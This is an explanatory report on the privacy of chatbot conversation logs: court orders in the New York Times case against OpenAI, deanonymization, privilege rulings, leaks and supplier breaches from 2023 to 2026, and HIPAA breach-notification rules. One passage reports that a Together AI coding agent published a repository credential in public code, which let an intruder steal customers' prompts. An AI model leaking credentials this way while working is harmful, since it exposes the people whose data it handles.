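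Language models have made it much easier to identify people from redacted text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used commercially available models with web search on redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews its chatbot had conducted with scientists. The models linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases the person interviewed. Scientists describing their research are unusually easy to find because their publications are online. A long conversation about a lawsuit, a rare illness or a small company might also contain details that can be matched to public information, unlike a recipe request.

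The protective order gives users some protection, although the commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both it and de-identification "nonsense". AOL put its data online, where anyone could try to identify its users. OpenAI says it gave the plaintiffs access under controls designed to stop them from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case, and a lawyer who tried to trace a user for another purpose would risk punishment by the court. But the order cannot stop a reviewer from recognizing someone by accident. Similarly, the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* found a protective order insufficient because the other side would still see the conversations.

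The first version of the sample showed how hard it is to protect privacy in free text while keeping the text useful. OpenAI produced it on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang counted 15.4 million logs, which means an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

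Stein upheld the production of the chats on January 5, when the plaintiffs had only the heavily redacted version. Ten days later, Wang found that the redactions had made the evidence worthless to them. The judges' reasoning therefore justifies limited, supervised access more convincingly than it shows that the chats had become anonymous.

### Another 88 million conversations

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the order covered 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied books and articles. These came in two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, and brought the total to 108 million. That total may count some conversations twice, because OpenAI said the additional sets came from the same body of data as the earlier 20 million.

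OpenAI had collected these conversations for Project Giraffe, its internal work on models that repeat copyrighted text. According to the sanctions motion that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed on July 9, OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the larger set by June 2023, before any of the plaintiffs sued. OpenAI's deletion rules exempt de-identified chats, so if a user deleted an old conversation in 2024, a copy could still be in this set, and the court's order would cover it.

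The new logs cannot replace the original sample because they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages while answering. They can help show what the model had memorized, but not what it took from news sites in real time. OpenAI had opposed producing them, calling them unrepresentative. In May 2026 it said that the 78 million logs had been available since April 2025 on a computer set up for the plaintiffs' inspection. The plaintiffs replied that this "makes no sense", given how long OpenAI had fought to withhold them.

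### The claim that OpenAI destroyed evidence

In the July motion, the plaintiffs ask the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the logs. They say it deleted billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs, and compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions. OpenAI can decompress stored chats, as it did to create the sample, but it cannot recover deleted ones.

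The plaintiffs' most specific complaint is that OpenAI replaced some of the 20 million conversations they chose. They say it replaced over a million because the originals had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They put the combined loss at 10% of the sample, although their figures add up to a little under 9% unless "over a million" means well over. The plaintiffs chose the sample in August and OpenAI first produced it in December, so some of these deletions could have happened after the general preservation duty ended on September 26. OpenAI would still have had to explain why it allowed them, because a party to a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence even without a specific order.

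The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about whether it could search its logs. In May 2025 its witness, Vincent Monaco, swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The plaintiffs say that when they questioned him again in April 2026, he admitted that OpenAI had already built such tools for Project Giraffe. The two statements may conflict less than they suggest, because searching 78 million prepared conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones. But if the plaintiffs had known about the prepared set, they could have asked for it before spending months negotiating a new sample.

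They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs, treat it as proven that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their work, tell the jury about the deletions, and make OpenAI pay their costs. Under the federal rules, a court may act to repair the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. The court may presume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

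Wang had already found that OpenAI's lawyers obstructed Monaco's first deposition, and in February 2026 she said there was an "ongoing issue" about compliance with the preservation order. Intent is harder to judge from outside. The plaintiffs say Monaco conceded that OpenAI took no steps to comply, but the public version of their motion omits his words. In May 2025, OpenAI had told Wang it was "taking the steps it can".

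OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in August. It accused the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to the millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's account of the litigation, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, listed no ruling on sanctions as of November 25, 2026. The larger question of fair use was also undecided at the start of that month, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

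### Keeping logs and deleting them both carry legal risk

Under these rulings, an opponent can demand the conversations a provider keeps, but can also accuse it of destroying evidence if it continues deleting them after someone sues. Deletion is the greater risk for the provider, because a finding that it deliberately destroyed evidence can damage its whole defense, while the loss of privacy from keeping too much falls mostly on users. A cautious company lawyer will therefore tend to recommend keeping more.

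A company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter to a lawsuit. Before then, it has more freedom to delete logs. A provider that has always deleted chats after 30 days has no older ones to hand over, and no one can punish it for following that schedule before it had reason to expect a suit. A large provider may not keep this freedom for long. The Times case is nearly three years old, and a company facing one lawsuit after another may always have some logs that could be evidence.

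A narrower preservation order would help. The news organizations say that early in the case they asked for one requiring OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. By their estimate, OpenAI would have kept at most six conversations in every 100,000. OpenAI said it had no tool for this search. If the plaintiffs are right about Project Giraffe, a version of the search may have been possible, and the court could have avoided halting the deletion of all other conversations. The drawback is that a provider with such a tool could also use it to search all its users' conversations for the police.

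### Criminal cases, privilege and police searches

Prosecutors and opposing parties can sometimes obtain chatbot conversations without going to the provider. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal agents had seized documents that a financial executive accused of fraud had made with Claude to work out his defense and had later shared with his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York rejected the executive's claim of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. He also rejected protection for work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, because the executive's lawyers had not told him to make the documents.

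In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan the same month, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who was suing without a lawyer. The two results can be partly reconciled because she was representing herself, which made the materials her own preparation for the case. Work-product protection also survives disclosure to an outsider unless the disclosure makes an opponent likely to obtain the material, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person who could receive a disclosure. The rulings still disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot is like telling a third party, and neither binds other courts.

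Police can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known warrant of this kind. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless ChatGPT prompts. They asked OpenAI for information on the account used to enter those prompts. The request was fairly narrow because the agent already had the text and was seeking a particular suspect. A demand for information on everyone who had asked about a certain drug or protest would include many people who weren't suspected of anything.

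The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues that police should need a warrant to read chatbot conversations and that providers should resist bulk demands. US courts have required warrants for the contents of emails and for long-term phone location records, even though companies hold both. But a warrant requirement would not have helped the people in the Times sample, because it restricts the government, not private parties in a civil suit.

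In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a broader protection he called "AI privilege", comparing talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer. Such a privilege could keep intimate conversations out of divorce cases and prosecutions. It could also help OpenAI withhold evidence of what its product had written, unless lawmakers separated the user's secrets from the company's conduct. Doctors and lawyers owe professional duties in return for legal confidentiality, and lawmakers would have to decide what a chatbot provider owes its users. A privilege would limit what a court could see, but the provider would still hold logs that could be stolen.

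## Exposures of chatbot conversations, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, software bugs, unlocked databases, share buttons and break-ins at suppliers exposed chatbot conversations to people who, unlike the lawyers reading ChatGPT logs in the Times case, had no judge supervising them. Criminals caused only some of these incidents. In several others, the only outsider known to have seen the data is the researcher who reported the problem.

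### Bugs in ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and published a technical explanation later that week.

The fault affected a cache, a fast temporary store that the server uses to avoid querying its main database for every request. The server and the cache communicated over a shared pool of connections, and each connection returned answers in the order the server had requested them. Suppose the server requests Ana's chat titles but cancels the request after sending it. The answer still arrives and stays unread on the connection. When the server reuses that connection to request Ben's titles, it receives Ana's instead. Usually the leftover data was of a different type from the data requested, so the user got an error message. When the types matched, the server accepted the data as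 valid.

The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to reach the cache. A server change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday greatly increased the number of canceled requests, and so the chance of a mix-up.

Besides titles, some users may have seen the first message of another person's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. The bug may also have revealed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four digits of card numbers of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. A stranger could see these details only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had been seen. It notified the subscribers whose payment information was at risk. Its account does not include the number of people whose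 chat titles were visible, though a title such as "Leave request for depression treatment" can reveal more than the last four digits of a card number.

A shorter retention period would hardly have helped, because the bug affected people who were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

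In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found a flaw that put whole ChatGPT histories at risk, though there is no sign that anyone used it against an ordinary user. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the attack. The attacker would create a public ChatGPT conversation containing a chart and a preview of some web code, then send the link to a victim. To draw the chart, ChatGPT loaded a library with a mathematical keyboard, which accepted commands without checking them properly. This let the attacker's code run on ChatGPT's own site under the victim's login, where it could copy every private conversation to another server and act in the victim's name.

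Parameter Labs reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI confirmed it on October 21, raised its rating to critical, and finished fixing it on October 26. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000. The researchers had tested the attack only on their own accounts and harmed nobody, but someone else could have found the flaw first. In this case, deleting old chats would have protected users, because the code could take only what was still in the account.

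### Databases and files open to the internet

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, took minutes to find a DeepSeek database that required no password. They first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. They then checked ports, or numbered channels, other than the two that websites normally use. Two of these led to a database running on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store logs. Anyone could enter commands through the database's built-in web page, and a single command listed all the tables.

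One table had more than a million log entries, including conversations in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which work like passwords for software. The oldest entries dated from January 6. Wiz published its findings on January 29, after DeepSeek had secured the database, and Fortune (2025) reported them that week. The table therefore covered about three weeks at most, though the database may have been open for a longer or shorter time.

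One exchange can generate many log entries, so a million entries also does not mean a million conversations. Wiz stopped after listing what was there, for ethical reasons, and did not count the affected users. It reported warning DeepSeek but did not mention any warning to users, and nobody has established whether others found the database first. The conversations were in an operational log, separate from users' visible chat history, so deleting a chat in the app may not have removed it from this log.

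A year later, an independent researcher who goes by Harry found a much larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI, a phone app whose maker claims more than 50 million users. The app is a "wrapper" that passes questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and keeps its own copy of the conversation. Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, and downloaded and analyzed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. Some had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or asked for help writing a suicide note. The files contained each user's complete history, including chat times, the model chosen and the name given to the chatbot.

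The app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Google's Firebase, a service that stores data for mobile apps and lets each developer write rules for who may read it. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that a common mistake is to leave these rules public, so that anyone with the project's address can read, change or delete the data without logging in. 404 Media describes a slightly different weakness in this case, in which outsiders could easily register as "authenticated" users and then access storage that should have limited each person to their own files.

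The total of 300 million comes from Harry, but it is plausible because it works out at 12 messages per user, against about 17 in the sample. Harry alerted Codeway on January 20, 2026, and the company reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that the database may have been open long before then, and that it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied it. At least one outsider obtained conversations, since Harry took a million messages.

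A person who used ChatGPT through this app could easily have checked the wrong policy to find out how long their chats would be kept. OpenAI's 30-day limit on API logs does not apply to copies kept by the app's developer, who also decides how well to secure them.

Bondu, which makes an AI toy, had a web portal that checked whether visitors had an account but not whose records they should see. According to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 logs of children talking to the toy. The company fixed the flaw after researchers found it.

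The exposure at 302.ai in October 2026 involved more data but probably far fewer conversations. 302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to several companies' models. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that one of its storage buckets, which held files on Microsoft's Azure cloud, was open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio took up almost all the space. About 144,000 files, or 0.8%, were individual chat logs, and a further 26,000 ZIP archives contained conversation summaries, prompts, replies and attachments.

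Some of the logs included dates of birth, contact information and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from a well-known sex doll maker's customer support chatbot. People who contacted the company may never have heard of 302.ai, so they had no reason to look up how it stored their messages.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain how it happened. They found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot see who accessed an open bucket before them.

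Unlike these cases, a leak at Vyro AI, a developer in Pakistan, gives some idea of how much keeping logs for less time would help. In 2025 Cybernews found one of the company's servers leaking live logs from three apps, ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) reports a leak of 116 gigabytes from a company that claims 150 million downloads. But the server held only a few days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*.

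Anyone who visited once would therefore have found only a few days of prompts, while a visitor to Codeway's database could find complete histories. But a thief who returned every few days could build up a full archive, and search engines had already made the server easy to discover. The logs also contained authentication tokens, which keep a user logged in. A thief might have used one to open the user's account and read older chats that were no longer on the server. A company can reduce this risk by keeping tokens out of its logs, however long it keeps the logs.

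### Share buttons

A share button turns a conversation into a web page. The user usually expects only the people who receive the link to read it, but a search engine can also list the page if it finds the address and the site does not block indexing.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT offered a checkbox that let search engines find a shared conversation. In late July, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some about mental health and relationships, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. Forbes reported in August that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. ChatGPT users had ticked a box, though many may not have understood it, whereas Grok published a page whenever someone pressed the share button and did not warn them that it would be searchable.

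Those two counts measure different things. The ChatGPT figure includes only the pages found by one set of searches, so the true number of listed pages could have been much higher. Nobody knows how many people read the pages or how long each one was searchable, since that depended on when the user had shared it.

The problem recurred a year later at other companies. In July 2026, public Claude links appeared in search results, and the pages contained API keys, cryptocurrency wallet details and résumés, according to International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) reports that in October, researchers collected more than 6,800 links that people had created to share material from Meta's assistant, Muse. They did not use a search engine, but found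 the links in public records of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses. Meta paused the sharing feature.

DNS records contain the name of a site but not the rest of a web address, so the links could appear there only if the part identifying each shared item was in the site name. A long random link can work as a password if nobody else sees it, but the organizations that run DNS servers see every name their users look up, and some sell or publish the records. The links would still have been exposed if the pages had been kept out of Google. Requiring recipients to log in would have protected the shared items but made sharing harder.

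A provider could argue that sharing exposures are not breaches, because the user chose to publish the page and the software worked as designed. That argument is fairly convincing for someone who ticked a box labeled "discoverable", but much less so for a Grok user who meant to send one conversation to one person. InternetUA advises ChatGPT users to check the list of shared links in their settings and delete old ones, but deleting a link does not remove copies that other people have already saved.

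### Suppliers with their own copies

The most consequential cases of late 2026 involved companies that most users of the affected products had not chosen. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, sent some of its customers' AI chats to Fireworks AI, an inference provider that runs models on its own computers for other companies. Notion used Fireworks partly for a feature called Insights, which sorted chats into categories to show customers how they were using AI.

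*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attackers first broke into a cloud company that ran development machines for Fireworks, on October 23. The next day they used that access to reach the Fireworks machines, where they obtained datasets, credentials and incomplete copies of models belonging to some customers. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that makes money by reselling stolen access to language models.

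It took another 16 days for Notion's customers to hear about it. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had obtained a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data.
- Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on November 4.
- On November 6, Fireworks said that the attackers might have taken real customer data after all.
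- Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion wrote to the affected customers on November 9.

Notion acted quickly once it had the facts, and most of the delay came before then. Its early deletion was a sensible way to stop further theft, but it meant Notion had to rely on Fireworks for a copy of what the attackers had taken.

The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, the accounts that teams share. Notion describes most of the transcripts as "unattributable" because they weren't labeled with an author or workspace. Notion could evidently still match them to its own records, since it told customers which chats to review. An outsider would have only the text, though that may name a doctor or an employer. Notion advised customers to treat the material as exposed and to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026)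 says that Notion reported a week later that the attackers had also obtained API keys for outside services.

Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some. This is the clearest case so far of a failed no-retention promise having consequences, because the attackers would have had no stored transcripts to take if Fireworks had kept its promise.

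At Together AI, another inference provider, an intruder stole customers' prompts that had been saved for software testing. Together AI told customers in November, in *Security event* (2026), that an incident had affected some of the prompts they sent in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples, mainly from four days, in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and the intruder used it to download the samples. Any employee could have made the same mistake, and it exposed customers' prompts only because someone had decided to keep real prompts for testing.

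NEAR AI sells private access to models. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a program that runs language models, and took over one of the company's servers. The intruder downloaded the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system and account details for about 100 users. On November 8 the intruder could also have watched requests that were not yet in storage, as the server processed them. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had accessed the stored conversations in its discontinued Private Chat service.

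A breach at a supplier does not always expose conversations. In November 2025, attackers breached Mixpanel, an analytics company used by OpenAI, and obtained names, email addresses and other account data of some OpenAI API users, but no chats.

### A search for stolen prompts

Most of these incidents came to light because someone found an open database by chance or noticed an attack. In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos instead searched for thefts deliberately. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos researchers put secrets into about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services between July and November. The secrets included unique web links and working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one place, so if anyone used it, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and which company had received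 it.

Researchers found attackers inside three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in had begun in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that the provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model. So the attackers must have been copying traffic as it arrived. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users to keep access.

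Misuse was confirmed in this case, unlike in most of the others. The accounts were bait, so the attackers gained nothing from them, but the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The inference is strong for the October periods. If attackers took every one of Dragos's requests without being able to recognize them, it is hard to see how they could have missed other customers' requests.

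Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention setting. The setting cannot stop an intruder from reading prompts as they arrive, but it limits the loss, because an intruder who watches traffic for an hour gets only that hour's prompts instead of an archive that may go back years.

Some of the leaks Dragos found required no break-in. One marketplace for AI services sends each customer's request to the seller offering the lowest price, and sellers could record the prompts they received. Dragos traced several sellers to what looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' test servers. Some customers had not chosen this marketplace, because a separate routing service had been quietly forwarding part of its traffic there.

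The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked with a no-collection or zero-retention setting. An automated visit does not prove that a person read the prompt, since security software often opens links to check them. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

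OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on November 22. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It did not name the removed providers, so customers who had not received a notice could not independently check whether their prompts had gone to one of them.

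Two days later, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests had zero data retention, so if MiniMax's account is right, the monitoring created records that customers had asked it not to create. A private link can be enough to open a confidential document. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. It said it had found no sign of prompts or replies reaching outsiders, apart from the visits to the links.

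### What outsiders are likely to find

We cannot tell from these incidents which kind of failure is most common, because they are only the ones that outsiders happened to find. Anyone can scan the internet for unsecured databases, and Harry used a scanning tool that found the Firebase mistake in 103 of 200 iOS apps. That proportion is high, but it applies to the apps Harry chose to scan and is not an estimate for chatbots in general. No case of an employee reading an ex-partner's conversations appears here, but such cases may have happened, since outside researchers would have no way to detect them.

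The lack of known misuse is also hard to interpret, because planted keys reveal a theft only if the thief uses them. A thief who blackmailed someone over a conversation about an affair would not trigger any of Dragos's traps, and the victim might not know where the information came from. Dragos's count of three providers is therefore a minimum for the services it tested, which were mostly those that developers and businesses reach through software rather than consumer apps.

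The cases also cannot show whether large providers are safer than small ones. The biggest open stores belonged to smaller companies and intermediaries, which is consistent with their having weaker security. But calculating a rate would require knowing how many companies of each size had no incident, and nobody has that figure. The cases cluster in late 2026 partly because Dragos had started looking for them.

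The table groups the main cases by cause. Their sizes are not comparable because they are counted in different units, such as messages, log entries and files. A dash means no reliable figure or date is public.

| Cause | Incident | What outsiders could read | Duration | Who found it | Known misuse | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | ChatGPT cache, March 2023 | Chat titles, possibly some first messages; payment details of 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | Nine hours for payment details, possibly longer | Users saw strangers' titles | None | Public and subscribers with payment details at risk, within days |
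| Software bug | ChatGPT shared-link flaw, October 2026 | Potentially a victim's whole chat history | Eight days from report to fix; earlier period – | Parameter Labs | None; researchers used their own accounts | OpenAI, October 18 |
| Open storage | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats | –; entries went back to January 6 | Wiz | None | DeepSeek, before Wiz published on January 29 |
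| Open storage | Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | 300 million messages from over 25 million users | – | Harry, an independent researcher | None; Harry copied a sample | Codeway, January 20 |
| Open storage | 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | – | Cybernews | None | 302.ai, before reports on October 21 |
| Sharing design | ChatGPT and Grok, summer 2025 | Nearly 4,500 ChatGPT and over 370,000 Grok conversations | – | Journalists | None | Public, July and August |
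| Third party | Notion chats at Fireworks, October 2026 | Chats from under 1% of workspaces; some API keys | Theft followed access on October 24 | Fireworks told Notion | Theft; later use of the chats – | Notion, November 2; customers, November 9 |
| Third party | Three inference providers, July to November 2026 | Planted prompts and almost certainly customers' prompts | Earliest break-in began in mid-July | Dragos | Attackers tried the planted keys | The providers, from Dragos; OpenRouter's customers, by November 22 |

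## The US healthcare breach notification rule

Since September 2009, HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule has defined which leaks of patient records count as breaches, who must be told and how soon. It leaves US hospitals much less choice about whom to warn and when than Notion or DeepSeek had. Notion's customers learned 16 days after the theft that attackers had stolen their chats, and Wiz mentioned no warning to DeepSeek's users. The rule generally does not cover what people type into a consumer chatbot. But many of those conversations contain the same information as a medical file, and the US health department has already faced most of the questions that a rule for conversation logs would raise.

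The rule applies to "covered entities" (health plans, most health care providers, and the clearinghouses that process claims) and their "business associates" (vendors that handle patient data for them, such as billing companies). It covers protected health information, which is broadly any health information these organizations hold that can be linked to a patient.

### When a leak counts as a breach

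The text in force appears in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It presumes a breach whenever someone acquires, sees, uses or discloses patient information in a way that HIPAA's privacy rules do not permit. This includes employees who snoop in patients' files. To avoid notifying anyone, the organization must demonstrate a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. It has to consider at least four factors, which HHS (2013), the US Department of Health and Human Services, illustrated with examples when it adopted the test:

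- What the information is and how easily someone could tell whose it is. A list of names and hospital numbers is plainly identifiable. Discharge dates and diagnoses without names may be too, if the town is small or the diagnosis unusual.
- Who used or received it. Another clinic bound by HIPAA is a fairly safe recipient, while an employer might match treatment dates to days an employee was absent.
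- Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it. If a forensic examination of a recovered laptop shows that nobody opened the files, there was only an opportunity. Someone who opens a misaddressed letter has viewed it, even if she calls at once to report the mistake.
- How far the organization has reduced the risk, for instance by obtaining the recipient's assurance that they destroyed the data.

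The rule also has three exceptions, for honest mistakes by staff acting within their authority, accidental disclosures between authorized people at the same organization, and cases where the recipient could not have kept the information. HHS gives the example of a nurse who hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back before the patient can read them. An organization that relies on an exception or on the four factors must keep documents to prove its case. It can also skip the assessment and notify.

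Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to draft letters, and the vendor leaves a database of the conversations open to the internet for a week. One conversation is about a patient who needs six weeks off for depression treatment. Removing her name would not settle the first factor, because her employer could recognize her from the six-week absence. The second factor can't be assessed if nobody knows who visited the database. The decision then depends largely on the third factor. The clinic may not have to notify her if complete access records show that no outsider opened the data. Without such records, it will struggle to show a low probability of compromise and will probably have to notify her.

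In several of the open-database cases, nobody could tell whether criminals had copied the conversations before a researcher found them. Under the healthcare rule, that uncertainty counts against the company, so companies have a reason to keep good records of who opened a file, even if they delete the file itself quickly.

### Who must hear, and how soon

| Who must hear | When the duty applies | Deadline |
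|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Any breach of unsecured information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| Prominent news media | More than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction | The same |
| HHS, for large breaches | 500 or more people in total | At the same time as the affected people |
| HHS, for smaller breaches | Fewer than 500 people | Within 60 days of the end of the calendar year of discovery |
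| The vendor's client | Any breach of unsecured information at the vendor | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of the vendor's discovery |

The 500-person threshold for prompt notice to HHS applies to the total number of people affected, while the threshold for notifying the media applies to each state separately. A breach that affects 300 people in each of two states therefore requires prompt notice to HHS but not to the media. If a hospital discovers a breach affecting 499 people on January 2, 2026, it must write to them by March 3 but has until March 1, 2027, to notify HHS. HHS publishes an online list of breaches affecting 500 or more people.

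Notice must go out within 60 days at most, and a hospital that has every name and address after a week cannot wait until the deadline. The 60 days start when any employee or agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Police can delay a notice that would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security, either for a period they specify in writing or for up to 30 days if they ask orally.

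The notice must explain in plain language what happened, what types of information were involved, what the recipient should do, and what the organization is doing about it. The organization must send it by first-class mail, or by email if the person has agreed. If it lacks current addresses for ten or more people, it must run a toll-free number and either post a notice on its home page for 90 days or give notice through major local media.

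A notice that describes only the types of information involved would be much less useful for conversation logs than for patient data. A patient who learns that her Social Security number leaked knows what to protect, but a ChatGPT user who learns that "conversations" leaked may have to think back over several years of them. Notion could tell its customers which chats to review only because Fireworks still had a copy. Deleting everything promptly reduces what a breach can expose, but the provider may then be unable to tell users which information was exposed.

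The client's deadline normally starts when the vendor tells it about the breach, so a patient could wait 120 days to be notified without either of them missing a deadline. If the vendor legally acts as the client's agent, the vendor's knowledge counts as the client's, and both periods start together.

### The exemption for encrypted data

These duties apply only to "unsecured" information. HHS recognizes two ways to secure it, encryption and destruction. The encryption must be consistent with standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the key must not have been breached. HHS advises keeping the key on a separate device or in a separate location from the data. Redaction does not count as destruction, so a hospital cannot claim the exemption by blacking out names on paper records.

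The breach notification rule gives organizations a strong reason to encrypt, because a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop does not have to notify anyone and stays off the public list. The American Medical Association's guidance tells its members this. HIPAA's separate Security Rule is weaker because it makes encryption only "addressable". The security company NordLayer explains that an organization must therefore encrypt where reasonable and appropriate, use an equivalent alternative, or document why neither is reasonable.

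The exemption should not help a hospital, or a chatbot provider, that holds the key itself and is broken into through a stolen staff login. A similar exemption for conversation logs would therefore most help services whose provider has no usable key. But the public would not learn how often encrypted logs went missing, and would have to trust the company's judgment that the key was safe.

### Why HHS dropped the harm test

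The first version of the rule, HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), required an organization to notify people only if the incident posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to them. The organization judged that risk itself. HHS chose this test to match many state laws and to keep people from getting so many letters about trivial incidents that they stopped reading them.

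Some members of Congress told HHS that the test contradicted their intent, according to Bloomberg BNA. In 2010, HHS withdrew a nearly finished final version from White House review. HHS had received about 70 comments on the harm test, and about 60 supported it. Most supporters were health care providers, insurers and professional associations. They argued that the breached organization knows the incident best and can judge its likely effects, and that needless notices cause anxiety and then apathy. The ten or so opponents were mostly members of Congress and consumer groups, who wanted patients to judge the risk themselves. The split is weak evidence of which side was right, since organizations that would have to pay for notices had the most reason to comment.

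HHS replaced the test in January 2013 because it had concluded that judging "harm to an individual" was too subjective and would lead organizations to different answers. Some organizations had also set the threshold for notifying higher than HHS intended, and others could not tell whether the default was to notify or not. Several commenters had proposed asking whether the data was compromised, with a list of factors to consider, and HHS adopted much of their approach.

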